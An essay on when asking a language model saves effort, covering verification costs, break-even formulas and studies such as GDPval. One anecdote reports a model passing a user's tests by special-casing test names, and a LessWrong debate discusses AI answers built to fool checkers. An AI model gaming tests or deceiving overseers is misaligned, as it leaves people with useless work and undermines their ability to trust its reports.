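# Whether to use language models for easy questions or hard ones

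## The argument that models help with neither easy nor hard questions

People ask chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which run on large language models, for everything from a museum's opening hours to the proof of a theorem. One view, about as old as ChatGPT, is that the models help with hardly any of these questions. On this view, search engines already handle the easy ones, as they have for decades, and checking a model's answer to a hard one takes as long as working it out yourself.

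The set theorist Asaf Karagila defended a version of this argument for mathematics in 2026, saying that models are at best useful for finding possible sources, which the reader must then verify independently. Karagila added that nobody had obtained a serious result by asking ChatGPT to prove something from scratch. That claim is out of date, because AI systems have now proved major open problems. But better models don't automatically remove the need to check what they find.

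### What a search engine and a language model return

In conventional search, a search engine returns a ranked list of pages without answering the question itself. The user opens the pages and judges how far to believe each one from its site, author and date, and from whether the next result disagrees. If the question is about programming an iPhone and the page belongs to Apple, most people stop there. A lookup, meaning a question whose answer is on a page that one or two searches will find, might take a minute.

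A language model writes prose one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the answer is complete. Developers first train the model to predict enormous quantities of existing text, and then to produce answers that people or automatic tests rate well. Much of the output is true, but no step requires a statement to be based on a particular page. As a result, a plain answer comes without a source and can combine facts that don't belong together.

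An early comparison of ChatGPT with Google in Communications of the ACM reports that a language model wrongly credited the article's writer with a remark about AI and jobs. The writer had spoken at the 2017 Beijing conference in question, but another speaker there, Feiyue Wang, made the remark. The article also counted it in Google's favor that ChatGPT did not know who owned Twitter. It was more positive about Perplexity and You.com, which already combined a search engine with a model. Such hybrids are now common. Google's AI Overviews, for instance, are AI search answers, which a language model writes from web pages it has retrieved. The argument that models help with neither easy nor hard questions is older than most of these hybrids, and it is simplest to state for a model without search.

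### The four premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Conventional search answers easy questions as fast as a model does, and it shows the source.
2. A model's answer may be wrong, and a wrong answer does not look wrong.
3. An answer that nobody has checked is therefore worth little.
4. Checking the answer to a hard question costs about as much as working it out.

The conclusion is that the model helps with neither easy nor hard questions. A blogger quotes a shorter version by the economist Gary Smith in *AI can solve math olympiad problems but flunks tic-tac-toe* (2025). Smith argues that people who know the answer don't need to ask a model, and people who don't know it can't trust one. The blogger calls this literally true but easy to misinterpret. Smith's version leaves out the possibility that people who don't know the answer could check whether the model's answer is right.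 The longer argument needs premise 4 to address that possibility.

Premise 1 is about what to compare a model with. Hackaday's *The Right Benchmark For GPT* (2023) describes how Dan Maloney, who wanted to design a part for 3D printing, asked ChatGPT to write the code in OpenSCAD, a language for describing solid objects. The code had syntax errors, but it gave Maloney enough of a start to learn the language and finish the job. Hackaday argues that the model should be compared not with nothing, as people usually do with such stories, but with the search engine Maloney could have used.

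The programmer antirez complained at the start of 2024 that Google had become "a sea of spam", and was glad to no longer spend hours searching documentation for uninteresting details. If that is right, it weakens the claim that search is as fast as a language model, but not the claim that search shows where an answer came from.

The second premise contains two claims, one about how often models err and one about how the errors look. Two computer scientists made the second claim in December 2022, about a week after ChatGPT's release, when they warned that users could not tell when it was wrong unless they already knew the answer. They borrowed the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit, speech that aims to persuade without regard for truth, and argued that it fits a program whose training rewards plausible text. When they asked ChatGPT some basic questions about information security,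 most of the answers sounded right but were wrong. They expected the problem to persist as models improved, because the ability to sound convincing was improving as quickly as accuracy, and even experts might find the remaining mistakes harder to spot.

It helps to see how little a wrong answer needs to differ from a right one. In *ChatGPT and beam bending redux* (2025) a blogger asked ChatGPT how far the tip of a cantilever, a beam fixed at one end only, moves when a load $P$ acts at its midpoint. The correct answer, which ChatGPT gave, is

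$$\delta_{\text{tip}} = \frac{5PL^3}{48EI}$$

where $L$ is the beam's length, $E$ measures the stiffness of the material and $I$ depends on the shape of the cross-section. Suppose the model had put 24 where the 48 stands. The formula would have the same symbols and the correct units, and the paragraph around it would read exactly as well. A person who doesn't know the subject often gives it away, through hesitation or misused jargon. A model can write a wrong answer in the same assured textbook prose as a right one.

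Length and apparent effort are no better as clues. Smith, in *Retroactively Validated Hype* (2026), describes asking an OpenAI model for strategy advice on a game of chess with three modifications to the bishops and knights. The modifications cancel out, so the pieces stand, look and move as they do in ordinary chess. The model displayed 28 seconds of thinking and then produced 1,406 words, ending with encouragement to "enjoy the chaos and creativity" of pieces that move in unfamiliar ways. Anyone who plays chess can catch the mistake by working through the three changes, but an equally long wrong answer about an unfamiliar game would be much harder to dismiss.

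If errors are invisible on the surface, then somebody has to look underneath, and premises 3 and 4 are about what that costs. The beam shows premise 4 at its most persuasive. To find out whether 48 is right, an engineer can add up two movements. The midpoint drops by $P(L/2)^3/3EI$. Beyond the load the beam stays straight but tilted, at a slope of $P(L/2)^2/2EI$, and over the remaining length $L/2$ this lowers the tip further. So

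$$\frac{PL^3}{24EI} + \frac{PL^3}{16EI} = \frac{5PL^3}{48EI}.$$

That check is also the complete solution. The engineer could instead look up the formula in a handbook, but then they wouldn't have needed the model either.

Something similar happened on a much larger scale at Stack Overflow, a site where volunteers answer programming questions. Soon after ChatGPT's release, users posted thousands of its answers there. The answers took almost no effort to produce, but recognizing a bad one often required a detailed read by someone with expertise in the subject, and there were too few such people to keep up. Stack Overflow banned the answers within a week.

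### Three trials

One sceptic tested this complaint with three questions and, in a post on a discussion forum, counted no successes. The post was part of a conversation about whether a programmer was missing much by not using GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, so the test dates from the early years of chatbots.

For the first, the tester asked for code in Matlab, a programming environment for numerical work, to find the length of an arc of an ellipse. An exact formula exists in terms of what mathematicians call elliptic integrals. For an ellipse with half-axes $a$ and $b$, where $a$ is the longer, and an arc that starts at the end of the short axis, it is

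$$\text{length} = a\int_0^{\varphi}\sqrt{1-k^2\sin^2 t}\;dt, \qquad k^2 = 1-\frac{b^2}{a^2}.$$

Some books and programs take $k$ as the input and others take $k^2$, under nearly the same function name, so the two are easy to confuse. For an ellipse with half-axes 2 and 1, supplying $k$ to a function that takes $k^2$ gives a perimeter of about 9.05 instead of about 9.69. Both values lie between the circumferences of circles with radius 1 and radius 2, so a quick look won't reveal the error. The model's code used elliptic functions, as the tester had asked, and was wrong, but we can't tell whether it made this particular mistake because the tester kept neither the prompts nor the answers.

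This is a fair illustration of premise 2, but it supports premise 4 less than it might seem to. The tester eventually worked out a correct formula and confirmed it by numerical integration, in which a computer adds up many tiny pieces of the curve. The same method would quickly expose a wrong formula, without anyone having to derive the right one.

In the second question, the tester asked for a function that rises from 1 to infinity as its input goes from 0 to 1. The function had to be strictly increasing and differentiable (having a slope at every point before the end), with an adjustable parameter to control how late and how sharply it turns upward. The model's function lacked several of these properties. The tester didn't examine the Matlab program that the model also supplied, because even a correct implementation of the wrong function would be useless.

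Here the complaint was about time. Doing the job correctly took the tester no longer than asking and then determining whether the model had got it right, which is premise 4 almost word for word. It was not a very demanding job, though, for someone with the right background. One function that works is

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{1-x^n}$$

with $n$ at least 1, where a larger $n$ delays the climb: at $x = 0.9$ the function has reached about 5.3 if $n$ is 2, but only about 1.14 if $n$ is 20. The tester had also chosen this problem because of a recent need to solve it. A person who finds a question easy has little to gain from help with it, and the second trial can't show how things would go for somebody who would have needed an afternoon.

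The last question was a practical one about how to make an iPhone app respond to the user's choice of a dark or light display. A Google search found the answer just as quickly, and the results led straight to Apple's own documentation and a presentation from its developer conference. This example illustrates premise 1, including the part about sources. Oddly, the tester never reports an error in the model's answer, which scored zero because it added nothing to a search. The score of "none out of three" therefore combines two wrong answers with one that may well have been right, so it isn't an accuracy rate.

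Other users of that period had similar experiences with mathematics. In *Bing Copilot (ChatGPT-4) Flunks Math*, the computer scientist Doug McIlroy recorded nonsensical solutions to deliberately simple problems and insisted that they were typical. McIlroy saw little hope that more training text alone would improve the results until models could use proof assistants, which check an argument's logic mechanically. But in *how i use ai*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini reported in 2024, after a year of using models for at least a few hours a week, that they kept solving harder tasks and had made writing code at least 50% faster. The speedup is Carlini's own estimate, not the result of a timed experiment, though Carlini had long practice with the models, and running a program gives at least a partial check on whether it works.

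These early failures are a poor guide to how often a current model errs. The beam question was one of two that the blogger had first tried about two years earlier. ChatGPT failed badly then and would not correct one answer even after the blogger explained the mistake, but by July 2025 it got the cantilever right. Such progress weakens the first half of premise 2, that the answer may be wrong, but not the second half, because the remaining errors may be just as hard to see.

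### Recommendations that reject a premise

Much of the advice people give about using models comes down to denying one of the four premises. The two computer scientists who issued the warning in December 2022 did not conclude that ChatGPT was useless. They named three kinds of task that suited it:

- Tasks where the user can easily check the result, such as finding a bug, since a bug is usually simple to confirm once someone has pointed it out. This denies premise 4 for those tasks. They were more doubtful about writing new code, where checking for errors might take longer than doing the work by hand.
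- Tasks where truth is beside the point, such as fiction. Here premise 3 has no grip, because there is nothing to verify.
- Tasks where the training text itself contains a kind of answer key, with translation as the example. The web holds many pages in more than one language, which gives a model something reliable to learn from, and that weakens premise 2.

Programmers use the first of these as a working rule. *How I program with LLMs* (2025) advises asking for "work that is easy to verify". Hillel Wayne applies the same test in the newsletter Computer Things, but concedes that Google's first result would have worked as well for one of the newsletter's examples. Both deny that premise 4 holds for all hard questions.

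Another recommendation is to use a model for questions that would take an hour or so of searching, but not for quick lookups. On this view, premise 1 holds for questions that a search or two will settle, but search stops being competitive when the answer is scattered over many pages or buried in one of them.

Others would use the model only for their hardest questions. This again means rejecting premise 4 when the asker can test the answer, as a programmer can by running the code. When the asker can't, it requires rejecting premise 3 and holding that even an unconfirmed answer to a very hard question may be worth having.

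People who treat a model like a fallible colleague also dispute premise 3. A colleague's first suggestion is often wrong or incomplete, as are search results and published papers, but by questioning and discussing it, two people can reach a correct answer that neither had at the start.

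## Hard to find is not the same as hard to check

A question can be hard to answer without the model, or it can be hard to check whether a given answer is right. People usually call a question hard for the first reason, and premise 4 assumes that checking the answer then takes about as much time or money as working it out. That was true of the beam formula, where the check was the complete solution, but not of the arc of the ellipse, where numerical integration offered a quick check.

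The two costs can vary separately, which gives four kinds of task:

| | Cheap to check | Costly to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to solve** | Everyday: finding out what day of the week May 1 falls on next year. Technical: converting 40 miles to kilometers. | Everyday: baking a cake that contains no nuts. Technical: producing a large number that is the product of exactly two primes. |
| **Costly to solve** | Everyday: completing a sudoku. Technical: finding the two primes that somebody multiplied to get a 2,000-digit number. | Everyday: deciding which fridge on the market would suit you best. Technical: copying one figure out of each of a million PDFs. |

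If you bake a cake yourself, you know what went in, so leaving out nuts takes no effort. If somebody hands you a finished cake, you would need a laboratory test to be sure it has no nuts.

### How the two costs compare

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei sorts tasks by the gap between the effort of solving them and the effort of checking a solution. Sudokus and crosswords are much easier to check than to solve. Solving a sudoku means trying digits and backing out of dead ends. To check a finished one, you confirm that every row, column and box contains the digits 1 to 9 and that the digits printed at the start are unchanged. This takes a few minutes, however long the puzzle took to solve.

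Wei's other examples include a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write, although any layperson can quickly see whether it works. A layperson can see whether the photos load but not whether the site leaks passwords, so the quick check covers only part of what the owner wants to know.

Other tasks take about as much work to check as to do. Wei's example is adding two 900-digit numbers, where the obvious check is to do the addition again. Casting out nines, an old shortcut that compares the sums of the digits, doesn't help here. You would have to go through about 2,700 digits, more than the 1,800 in the original sum, and you would still miss an error that swapped two digits. Wei says the same of some data-processing programs, because following someone else's code can take as long as writing your own.

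In Wei's last class of tasks, checking an answer takes longer than proposing one. Fact-checking every statement in an essay might take longer than writing the essay. Anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether the diet is good for people in general.

The diet is a weaker example than it looks, because Wei compares the effort of checking an answer with the effort of proposing one, and proposing takes little effort if the answer can be wrong. Finding a diet that does improve people's health would take the same years of trials as checking one, so if we compare checking with solving, the diet belongs with the 900-digit sum. The essay is more like the cake, because someone who writes only about what they know can get every statement right as they write, while a fact-checker has to look each one up.

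In *LLM's Verification Problem*, Yang (2026) uses "hard to verify" as a relative term, meaning that checking takes almost as much work as solving, even if neither is difficult. Yang sets aside poems and paintings, which have no objective standard to check against, and gives two examples of hard verification.

The first is translation. Yang says that to really verify a translated paragraph, you'd have to translate it yourself. This is a little too strong, since someone fluent in both languages can often spot a mistranslation without writing a better version. But most people who ask for a translation can't read the original, so they can't translate it themselves or check the result.

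Yang's other example is a million PDFs, each with a particular table somewhere inside, sometimes as text and sometimes as a blurry image. The task is to copy the number in the second row and third column of each table. A model can do this, but to check any one answer you have to open the file, find the table and read off the number, which is the whole task again. At a minute per file, checking them all would take one person about eight years of full-time work. (Yang considers it circular to have a second model do the checking.)

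The asker could more quickly estimate what share of the numbers is right. Opening 400 files at random would take less than seven hours and would give that share to within about five percentage points. This may be enough for someone who wants an average over all the files, but it doesn't help someone who needs one particular number, because they still wouldn't know which of the other files contain errors.

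### One example against every case

How hard a claim is to check depends a great deal on its form. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, imagines multiplying two 1,000-digit primes and asking somebody to recover them from the product. No publicly known method would find them in a reasonable time. But if someone claims to have them, a computer can check the answer in a split second by multiplying the two numbers.

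If someone gives you a factor of a number, you can check it by dividing. If they tell you the number is prime, the obvious way to check is to rule out every possible factor. Similarly, if a chatbot finds a $90 flight to Lisbon, you can confirm it on the airline's page, but the claim that no flight is cheaper covers every airline and every combination of connections.

Mike Loukides ran into both kinds of claim in March 2023. Loukides (2023), in *Getting the Right Answer from ChatGPT*, multiplied the primes 99,999,787 and 99,999,821 to get

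$$9{,}999{,}960{,}800{,}038{,}127$$

and asked ChatGPT whether this number was prime and how it had determined that. ChatGPT answered, correctly, that the number was not prime, but it gave 29 as a factor. A single division shows that this is wrong, since it leaves a remainder of 10.

ChatGPT also supplied a program for Miller-Rabin, a standard test for primes. After Loukides fixed some syntax errors, the program looked right, but it didn't support the answer. When Miller-Rabin finds that a number isn't prime, it produces a "witness", a second number that proves this without being a factor. ChatGPT had treated the witness as a factor, and the witness wasn't 29 anyway.

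When asked to reconsider, ChatGPT wrote a simpler program, which was correct, and listed 193, 518,401 and 3,215,031,751 as the program's expected output. You can reject these factors without a calculator. Their last digits are 3, 1 and 1, so their product ends in 3, but Loukides's number ends in 7.

In early 2023, ChatGPT had not run either program. Many chatbots can now run the code they write, so this failure is mostly of historical interest. The checks still work the same way for any model.

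The test doesn't support Loukides's conclusion that if you need to know an answer is correct, you must be able to solve the problem yourself or do the research that solving it would require. Rejecting 29 as a factor takes one division, which a person can do without knowing how to factor a 16-digit number. However, that division doesn't check the verdict "not prime", which was right even though the reason given for it was wrong.

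Suppose ChatGPT had instead said that the number was prime. Someone checking this by division would have to try the 5,761,455 primes below 100 million, and would get almost to the end of the list before reaching 99,999,787. No one would do this by hand. A computer could do it quickly for this number, but couldn't do it for one with 2,000 digits.

Mathematicians can test whether a number is prime without trying every possible divisor. In each round of the Miller-Rabin test, a number that isn't prime has at most a one-in-four chance of passing, so its chance of passing twenty rounds is less than one in a trillion. A claim about every case can therefore be quick to check once someone has discovered a test like this, but nobody has found one for most such claims.

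One task can also include both forms. Wei mentions the problem of finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a standard size. It suits AlphaEvolve, a Google system that makes guesses, scores them automatically and improves on the best ones. A program can confirm that the 11 hexagons fit in a proposed arrangement and measure the outer hexagon. That is enough to show whether the arrangement beats the previous record, but not whether the outer hexagon is the smallest possible, which depends on every arrangement, including those nobody has tried.

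### Is checking easier in general?

AI alignment researchers, who work on getting AI systems to do what people intend, have argued about whether checking an answer is generally easier than producing one. They care because people may have to rely on AI systems for research that is too difficult to do without them. Paul Christiano, one of these researchers, has sometimes used the slogan "verification is easier than generation".

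*Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, a post by John Wentworth on the forum LessWrong, disputes the idea that checking a solution is easier than finding one. Wentworth argues that people who believe this are usually thinking of NP, which is roughly the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most experts expect that some of these problems take far longer to solve than to check, although nobody has proved it. But because NP excludes problems whose solutions are hard to check, it supports only the weaker claim that checking is easier than solving among problems that are easy to check.

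Wentworth's counterexample is a computer program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops. Anyone can write one, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can always determine whether an arbitrary program will halt.

Several commenters found this comparison lopsided. The writer needs only one program that halts and can pick the simplest, whereas the checker has to handle any program someone might submit. One commenter suggested the product of two primes as a better example. You can make one by multiplying two primes, but to check one given only the number, you generally have to factor it.

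Christiano also replied, comparing the halting problem to a request for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take very precise instruments and a definition of "tall", but you could just ask for more sand. Similarly, someone who wants a program that halts can reject any program that doesn't obviously halt.

Christiano also argued from everyday experience that reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one, and that investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. The response was that reviewing is easier only because reviewers don't have to catch everything. If missing an error carried the death penalty, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano answered that nobody would be competent to write papers under that standard either, and that delegation requires only a reasonable chance of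 catching a problem.

The sharpest disagreement was about answers designed to fool the checker. Sending back unclear work guards against honest mistakes, but it fails if the work only looks clear. Christiano pointed to a contest for C programs with hidden malicious behavior, where laypeople could recognize the tricks fairly quickly once someone had pointed them out. That doesn't show that they could find the tricks themselves. Reporting a security hole only requires showing that one exists, while calling a program secure is a claim about every line and every possible attack. Another commenter asked what use an AI system would be if it could report one problem after another, but nobody could trust it when it reported that there were none left.

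Some of this applies even to an ordinary chatbot that isn't deceptive. Its developers trained it partly on people's ratings of its answers, and raters can't mark down an error they don't notice.

Wentworth returned to the disagreement in 2024, in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, guessing that Christiano believes checking is generally easy. Wentworth believes the opposite and offers household goods as evidence. If you research a keyboard, water bottle or fridge in depth, you will usually find it is bad in some way you hadn't thought to look for. Buyers don't notice these flaws, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them.

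A commenter objected that “this is not a good characterization of Paul’s views”, and that Christiano considers it hard to tell whether a job candidate is any good. The fridge is evidence against the claim that checking is easy, but not against the claim that checking is easier than solving, which is the one Premise 4 is about. It may take days of reading to discover what is wrong with a fridge, whereas designing and building a better one would take years. Wentworth's household goods are therefore good evidence that people overlook flaws, but not that they might as well do the work themselves.

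In the discussion of Wentworth's first post, one commenter observes that checking a complete list of the things with some property can't be harder than making the list, because you could always make your own and compare. The same reasoning applies to any question with a single right answer. At worst, you solve it yourself and see whether the model agrees. For such questions, premise 4 describes the worst case, not the typical one. The reasoning fails when many different answers would do, as with cakes and essays, because you can't tell whether someone else's answer is good by comparing it with your own.

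Someone deciding whether to ask a chatbot a question only needs to consider that question, and they can often ask for an answer in a form that's easier to check. For example, instead of asking whether a contract is fair, they can ask which clauses are most likely to cost them money, and then read those clauses.

### What lowers the checking cost

An answer becomes easier to check when people do some of the work beforehand. Wei's clearest example is a competition mathematics problem, which takes a moment to grade with an answer key. The key is of limited use to someone with a question, since anyone who has it doesn't need to ask, but it is useful for testing a model. Loukides built the number from known primes, and so already had the answer key.

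Software tests are more helpful because you can write them without knowing the solution. For example, a test for a program that sorts names can check that the output contains exactly the same names as the input and that each name comes no later in the alphabet than the next. Wei points out that reading code for errors is tedious, but with tests that cover enough cases, you can check any number of attempts quickly.

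Preparation sometimes helps only a little. Wei imagines asking for the name of a Dutch soccer player. With a list of famous Dutch players, you could confirm many answers at a glance, but a name that isn't on the list might belong to a less famous player, so you would have to look it up.

The preparation also takes work. A commenter on Wentworth's 2024 post considers a contractor who delivers a large piece of an app. Software can prove that code meets a precise specification, but in the commenter's experience, writing that specification takes at least as much work as writing the code. In such cases, premise 4 is true again, with the effort moved to an earlier stage. Preparation is most worthwhile when one set of tests can check many answers.

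Easy checking helps developers train models, as well as helping users verify answers. Developers can train a model by having it attempt a task many times and rewarding the successful attempts, which is much easier if a program can identify them. Wei's "verifier's law" is that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. If so, models should be most accurate on questions whose answers are easiest to check, and people will need to check answers most carefully when checking is hardest.

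As support, Wei notes that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because researchers rarely build benchmarks from tasks they can't grade, so we don't learn how models were doing on those tasks.

How much a model helps also depends on the asker's own knowledge, and the person with the most to gain knows enough to recognize a right answer but not enough to produce it quickly. Expertise makes a problem easier to solve as well as easier to check, so an expert doesn't necessarily gain more from a model than a beginner does. The tester who asked for a rising function could judge the result, but could also write the function in about the same time. A complete beginner could neither write the function nor judge it.

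Most of Hillel Wayne's examples in *Making ChatGPT Useful* (2022), an issue of Computer Things, are of this kind. Wayne recommends using a model for tasks whose solutions are hard to find, easy to verify and easy to fix. In one example, Wayne asked ChatGPT for the property-based testing library for the programming language Rust, and it suggested quickcheck. With such a library, a programmer states something that should be true for every input, and the library tries many inputs to find an exception. Wayne could have found quickcheck by searching, but thought it was easier to confirm that it was a property-based testing library than to look through libraries for one.

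ChatGPT had called quickcheck the *most popular* library of its type. Checking that would have meant comparing quickcheck with all the others, but Wayne didn't need to know it.

The last part of the rule is that the solution should be easy to fix. The four premises don't include this, and they treat a wrong answer as worthless. Wayne uses TikZ, a language for describing diagrams in text, about once a year, and normally spends an hour relearning its syntax. ChatGPT's diagram wasn't great, but the code was valid and Wayne could easily modify it. Another time, Wayne asked for an example test using integers greater than 1, and the code also allowed 1. Fixing that means changing one number, since the unfamiliar syntax around it was already right. Wayne estimated the savings at 10 to 15 minutes on a large task.

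Some wrong answers are not useful starting points. Knowing 29 doesn't help anyone find 99,999,787, but Loukides could run the program in ChatGPT's second reply without changes.

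## When asking a model saves effort

A model can save you time even if it's usually wrong, and waste your time even if it's usually right. Whether asking is worthwhile depends on five quantities, all in the same units except the success rate:

- the solving cost $s$, which is what you would spend reaching the answer without the model
- the asking cost $q$, for writing the question, waiting for the answer and reading it
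- the checking cost $v$, for finding out whether the answer is right
- the success rate $p$, the probability that the model answers this kind of question correctly
- the loss $L$, which is what you lose by acting on a wrong answer

### Asking once and checking the answer

Suppose you ask a model once, check its answer, and solve the problem yourself if the answer is wrong. For now, assume that the check always reaches the right verdict and that your own solution would be right. You pay $q$ and $v$ every time, but you pay $s$ only when the model fails, so the expected cost is

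$$q+v+(1-p)s.$$

This is less than $s$ only when

$$q+v<ps.$$

The left side is the cost of trying the model, and the right side is the solving cost that it saves on average.

If checking an answer takes as much effort as solving the problem, so that $v=s$, the inequality can't hold. Even with a model that was never wrong, you would spend as much effort checking as solving, plus the effort of asking. Premise 4 is therefore enough to rule out checked use, but only if it's close to literally true. With a model that is right 80% of the time, you save effort as long as asking and checking together take less than 80% of the effort of solving.

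Here are four cases with made-up but plausible numbers, in minutes:

| Question | $s$ | $q$ | $v$ | $p$ | Ask once, then solve it yourself if needed | Ask until an answer passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.825 | 0.84 |
| Long search | 60 | 2 | 10 | 0.8 | 24 | 15 |
| Translation | 60 | 2 | 60 | 0.9 | 68 | 69 |
| Problem with a mechanical check | 600 | 5 | 5 | 0.05 | 580 | 200 |

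The model is most accurate on the lookup and the translation, but those are the two cases where using it wastes time. Even with a perfect model, you would spend 0.8 minutes on a lookup that takes half a minute without it, and 62 minutes on a translation that takes an hour. On the ten-hour problem, the model fails 19 times out of 20, but each attempt takes so little time that it's still worth trying.

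### Asking again

In the last column of the table, you keep asking until an answer passes the check. If every try has the same chance of success, whatever happened before, you need $1/p$ tries on average and spend

$$\frac{q+v}{p}.$$

This is less than $s$ under the same condition as before, $q+v<ps$, because each new try takes as long as the first and is as likely to succeed. But the amount you save can be very different. For the ten-hour problem, one try saves 20 minutes on average, and persisting saves 400.

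In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) derive the same formula for an AI agent that repeats each step of a task until a check accepts the result. When they tested GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, on long chains of arithmetic, its error rate varied sharply from one point in the chain to another. The results didn't fit the assumption of a single success rate and independent tries.

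A failure is evidence that the model finds the question hard. Suppose the model gets half your questions right 90% of the time and the other half right only 10% of the time. Its first answer to a question has a 50% chance of being right. After one failure the chance falls to 18%, because most of the questions it fails are from the harder half. If solving a question yourself takes an hour and each try takes 12 minutes, the first try is worthwhile and the second isn't. The 200 minutes in the table is likewise optimistic, because the model may be unable to solve that problem however often you ask.

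Persistence also requires a very accurate check. If the check accepts every right answer but also a share $a$ of the wrong ones, then by Zhao and colleagues' analysis the probability that an accepted answer is wrong is

$$\frac{(1-p)a}{(1-p)a+p}.$$

For the ten-hour problem, if a check let through 1% of wrong answers, 16% of the answers it accepted would be wrong. If it let through 5%, about half would be wrong.

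The programmer Glyph published the break-even rule as a ratio. *The Futzing Fraction* (2025) adds the time to write a prompt ($W$), run the model ($I$) and check the output ($C$) to the price of the model converted into working time ($E$). It then divides by the probability of success times the time a human would take:

$$FF=\frac{W+I+C+E}{P\,H}.$$

With $q=W+I+E$, the fraction is below 1 exactly when $q+v<ps$. Glyph's example is a 45-minute task with five minutes of writing, one of waiting and five of checking. The fraction is 0.49 if the model succeeds half the time, 0.98 if it succeeds a quarter of the time and 1.22 if it succeeds a fifth of the time. Glyph considers these assumptions absurdly generous and expects success rates to start at 50% and go down, since people almost always have to prompt more than once. But the success rate depends on the task, and it is above 50% when the model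 usually succeeds at the first attempt.

Glyph's explanation of why people misjudge these numbers is more convincing. When a ten-minute prompt finishes a four-hour job, it feels like magic, and the ones that failed are easy to forget. As with a slot machine, you may not notice that you spent six hours on ten-minute prompts to get that one win. Glyph suggests deciding before you start how long you'll keep trying.

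Such a limit would have helped the computer scientist William Bowman. *Against Vibes* describes how he spent eight hours and several million tokens trying to get Claude Opus 4.6 to write a program that turned descriptions of grammars into Haskell code. The resulting program passed the tests Bowman had given the model, partly by treating names from those tests as special cases, but it was useless. Bowman estimates that a correct version needs 300 to 400 lines and would have taken less than eight hours to write by hand.

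### Estimates from professional work

It's hard to measure all these quantities for real work, but OpenAI researchers have estimated most of them. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected tasks from professionals in 44 occupations, who had 14 years of experience on average. The work included spreadsheets, slide decks and design files. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the models' work with a professional's without being told which was which.

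The professionals reported taking an average of 404 minutes per task, and graders took 109 minutes to review the work. Checking therefore cost about 27% as much as solving, so a model should save time only if its success rate is above roughly 27%. The researchers counted a success whenever a grader preferred the model's work to the professional's. They then calculated how much faster an expert would be with the model than without it, using the same two formulas as above:

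| Model | Success rate | Speed if the expert tries once | Speed if the expert keeps trying |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12× | 1.39× |

GPT-4o is below the threshold, so it slows the expert down, and trying it repeatedly more than doubles the time. o4-mini is just above the threshold and saves almost nothing. With GPT-5, the average time per task falls from 404 minutes to about 360 with one try, or 291 with repeated tries. The cost falls a little more, by factors of 1.18 and 1.63 respectively.

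GPT-5 produced its work 90 times faster than the professionals, but reviewing and redoing that work uses up nearly all the apparent advantage. These are 2025 models, and newer ones succeed more often. But if the expert still spent 109 minutes reviewing each result, even a perfect model as quick as GPT-5 would make them only about 3.6 times faster.

The researchers calculated these speeds without timing experts as they worked with a model, and some of their assumptions make the models look worse than they are. For example, they assumed that the expert would redo the whole task whenever the grader preferred the professional's work or thought the model's was equally good. But when other experts rated GPT-5's losing work, they most often called it acceptable but not as good, and few people would spend another seven hours replacing acceptable work.

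Other assumptions favor the models. The calculation leaves out the time needed to write the instructions, which were detailed. When the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their length on average, GPT-5 did worse, so reducing $q$ can also lower $p$. The models also did better on tasks of under two hours than on longer ones, so the tasks that need redoing would tend to be longer than average, which a calculation from overall averages misses. The calculation also ignores the harm from serious mistakes, although experts rated roughly 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong.

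### Using an answer without checking it

People don't have to check everything. If you use the model's answer as it stands, the expected cost is

$$q+(1-p)L,$$

which is less than the cost of solving the problem when $(1-p)L<s-q$.

For the lookup in the table, using the model's answer unchecked saves time if a wrong answer would lose you less than four minutes. That is probably true if you're curious about an actor's age, so premise 3 is wrong in that case. Premise 3 is right about a museum's opening hours if a mistake would waste an hour's trip, because the expected loss is 3.3 minutes and checking the museum's website takes half a minute.

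*Evaluating and lowering AI hallucination cost* (2025) recommends considering both how much an error would matter and how hard the output is to check. The blog post's example of an ideal task is making images, because mistakes rarely matter and looking at a picture is usually enough to check it.

There are also many options between a full check and none. Suppose a check costs $v$ and catches a share $d$ of the model's errors, without ever rejecting a right answer. When it catches one, you pay $s$ to solve the problem instead of losing $L$. Compared with using the answer unchecked, the check pays only when

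$$v<(1-p)\,d\,(L-s).$$

If $L$ is less than $s$, there's no point in checking, because living with the error costs less than putting it right.

The translation shows how much difference a partial check can make. Suppose a mistranslation would cost you ten hours, and you could catch half of the bad translations by skimming for five minutes. The expected costs are then:

- 40 minutes if you ask and skim
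- 60 minutes if you translate it yourself
- 62 minutes if you ask and don't check
- 68 minutes if you ask and check everything

Skimming is the best of these options when a mistake would waste between 160 and 1,000 minutes. If it would waste less, you may as well trust the model, and if it would waste more, it's better to do the translation yourself.

*Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives a similar rule for choosing between levels of checking. A more thorough check is worthwhile only if the extra effort is no more than the extra loss it prevents. In the translation example, replacing the skim with a full check takes 55 more minutes and saves an average of only 27.

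Premise 4 compares solving a problem with checking the answer completely. Even if it's true, you may still save time with a check that catches only some of the errors. The museum and mistranslation examples also show that the right level of checking depends on $L$ as well as on the model, so no single level suits every question.

The software developer Orson Peters has a formula that combines checking and errors. As mathspp, a programming blog, reports it, the formula is

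$$\text{Cost}_{\text{LLM}}=\text{Cost(query)}+\text{Cost(verify)}+(1-P(\text{correct}\cap\text{relevant}))\cdot\text{Cost(bad)}.$$

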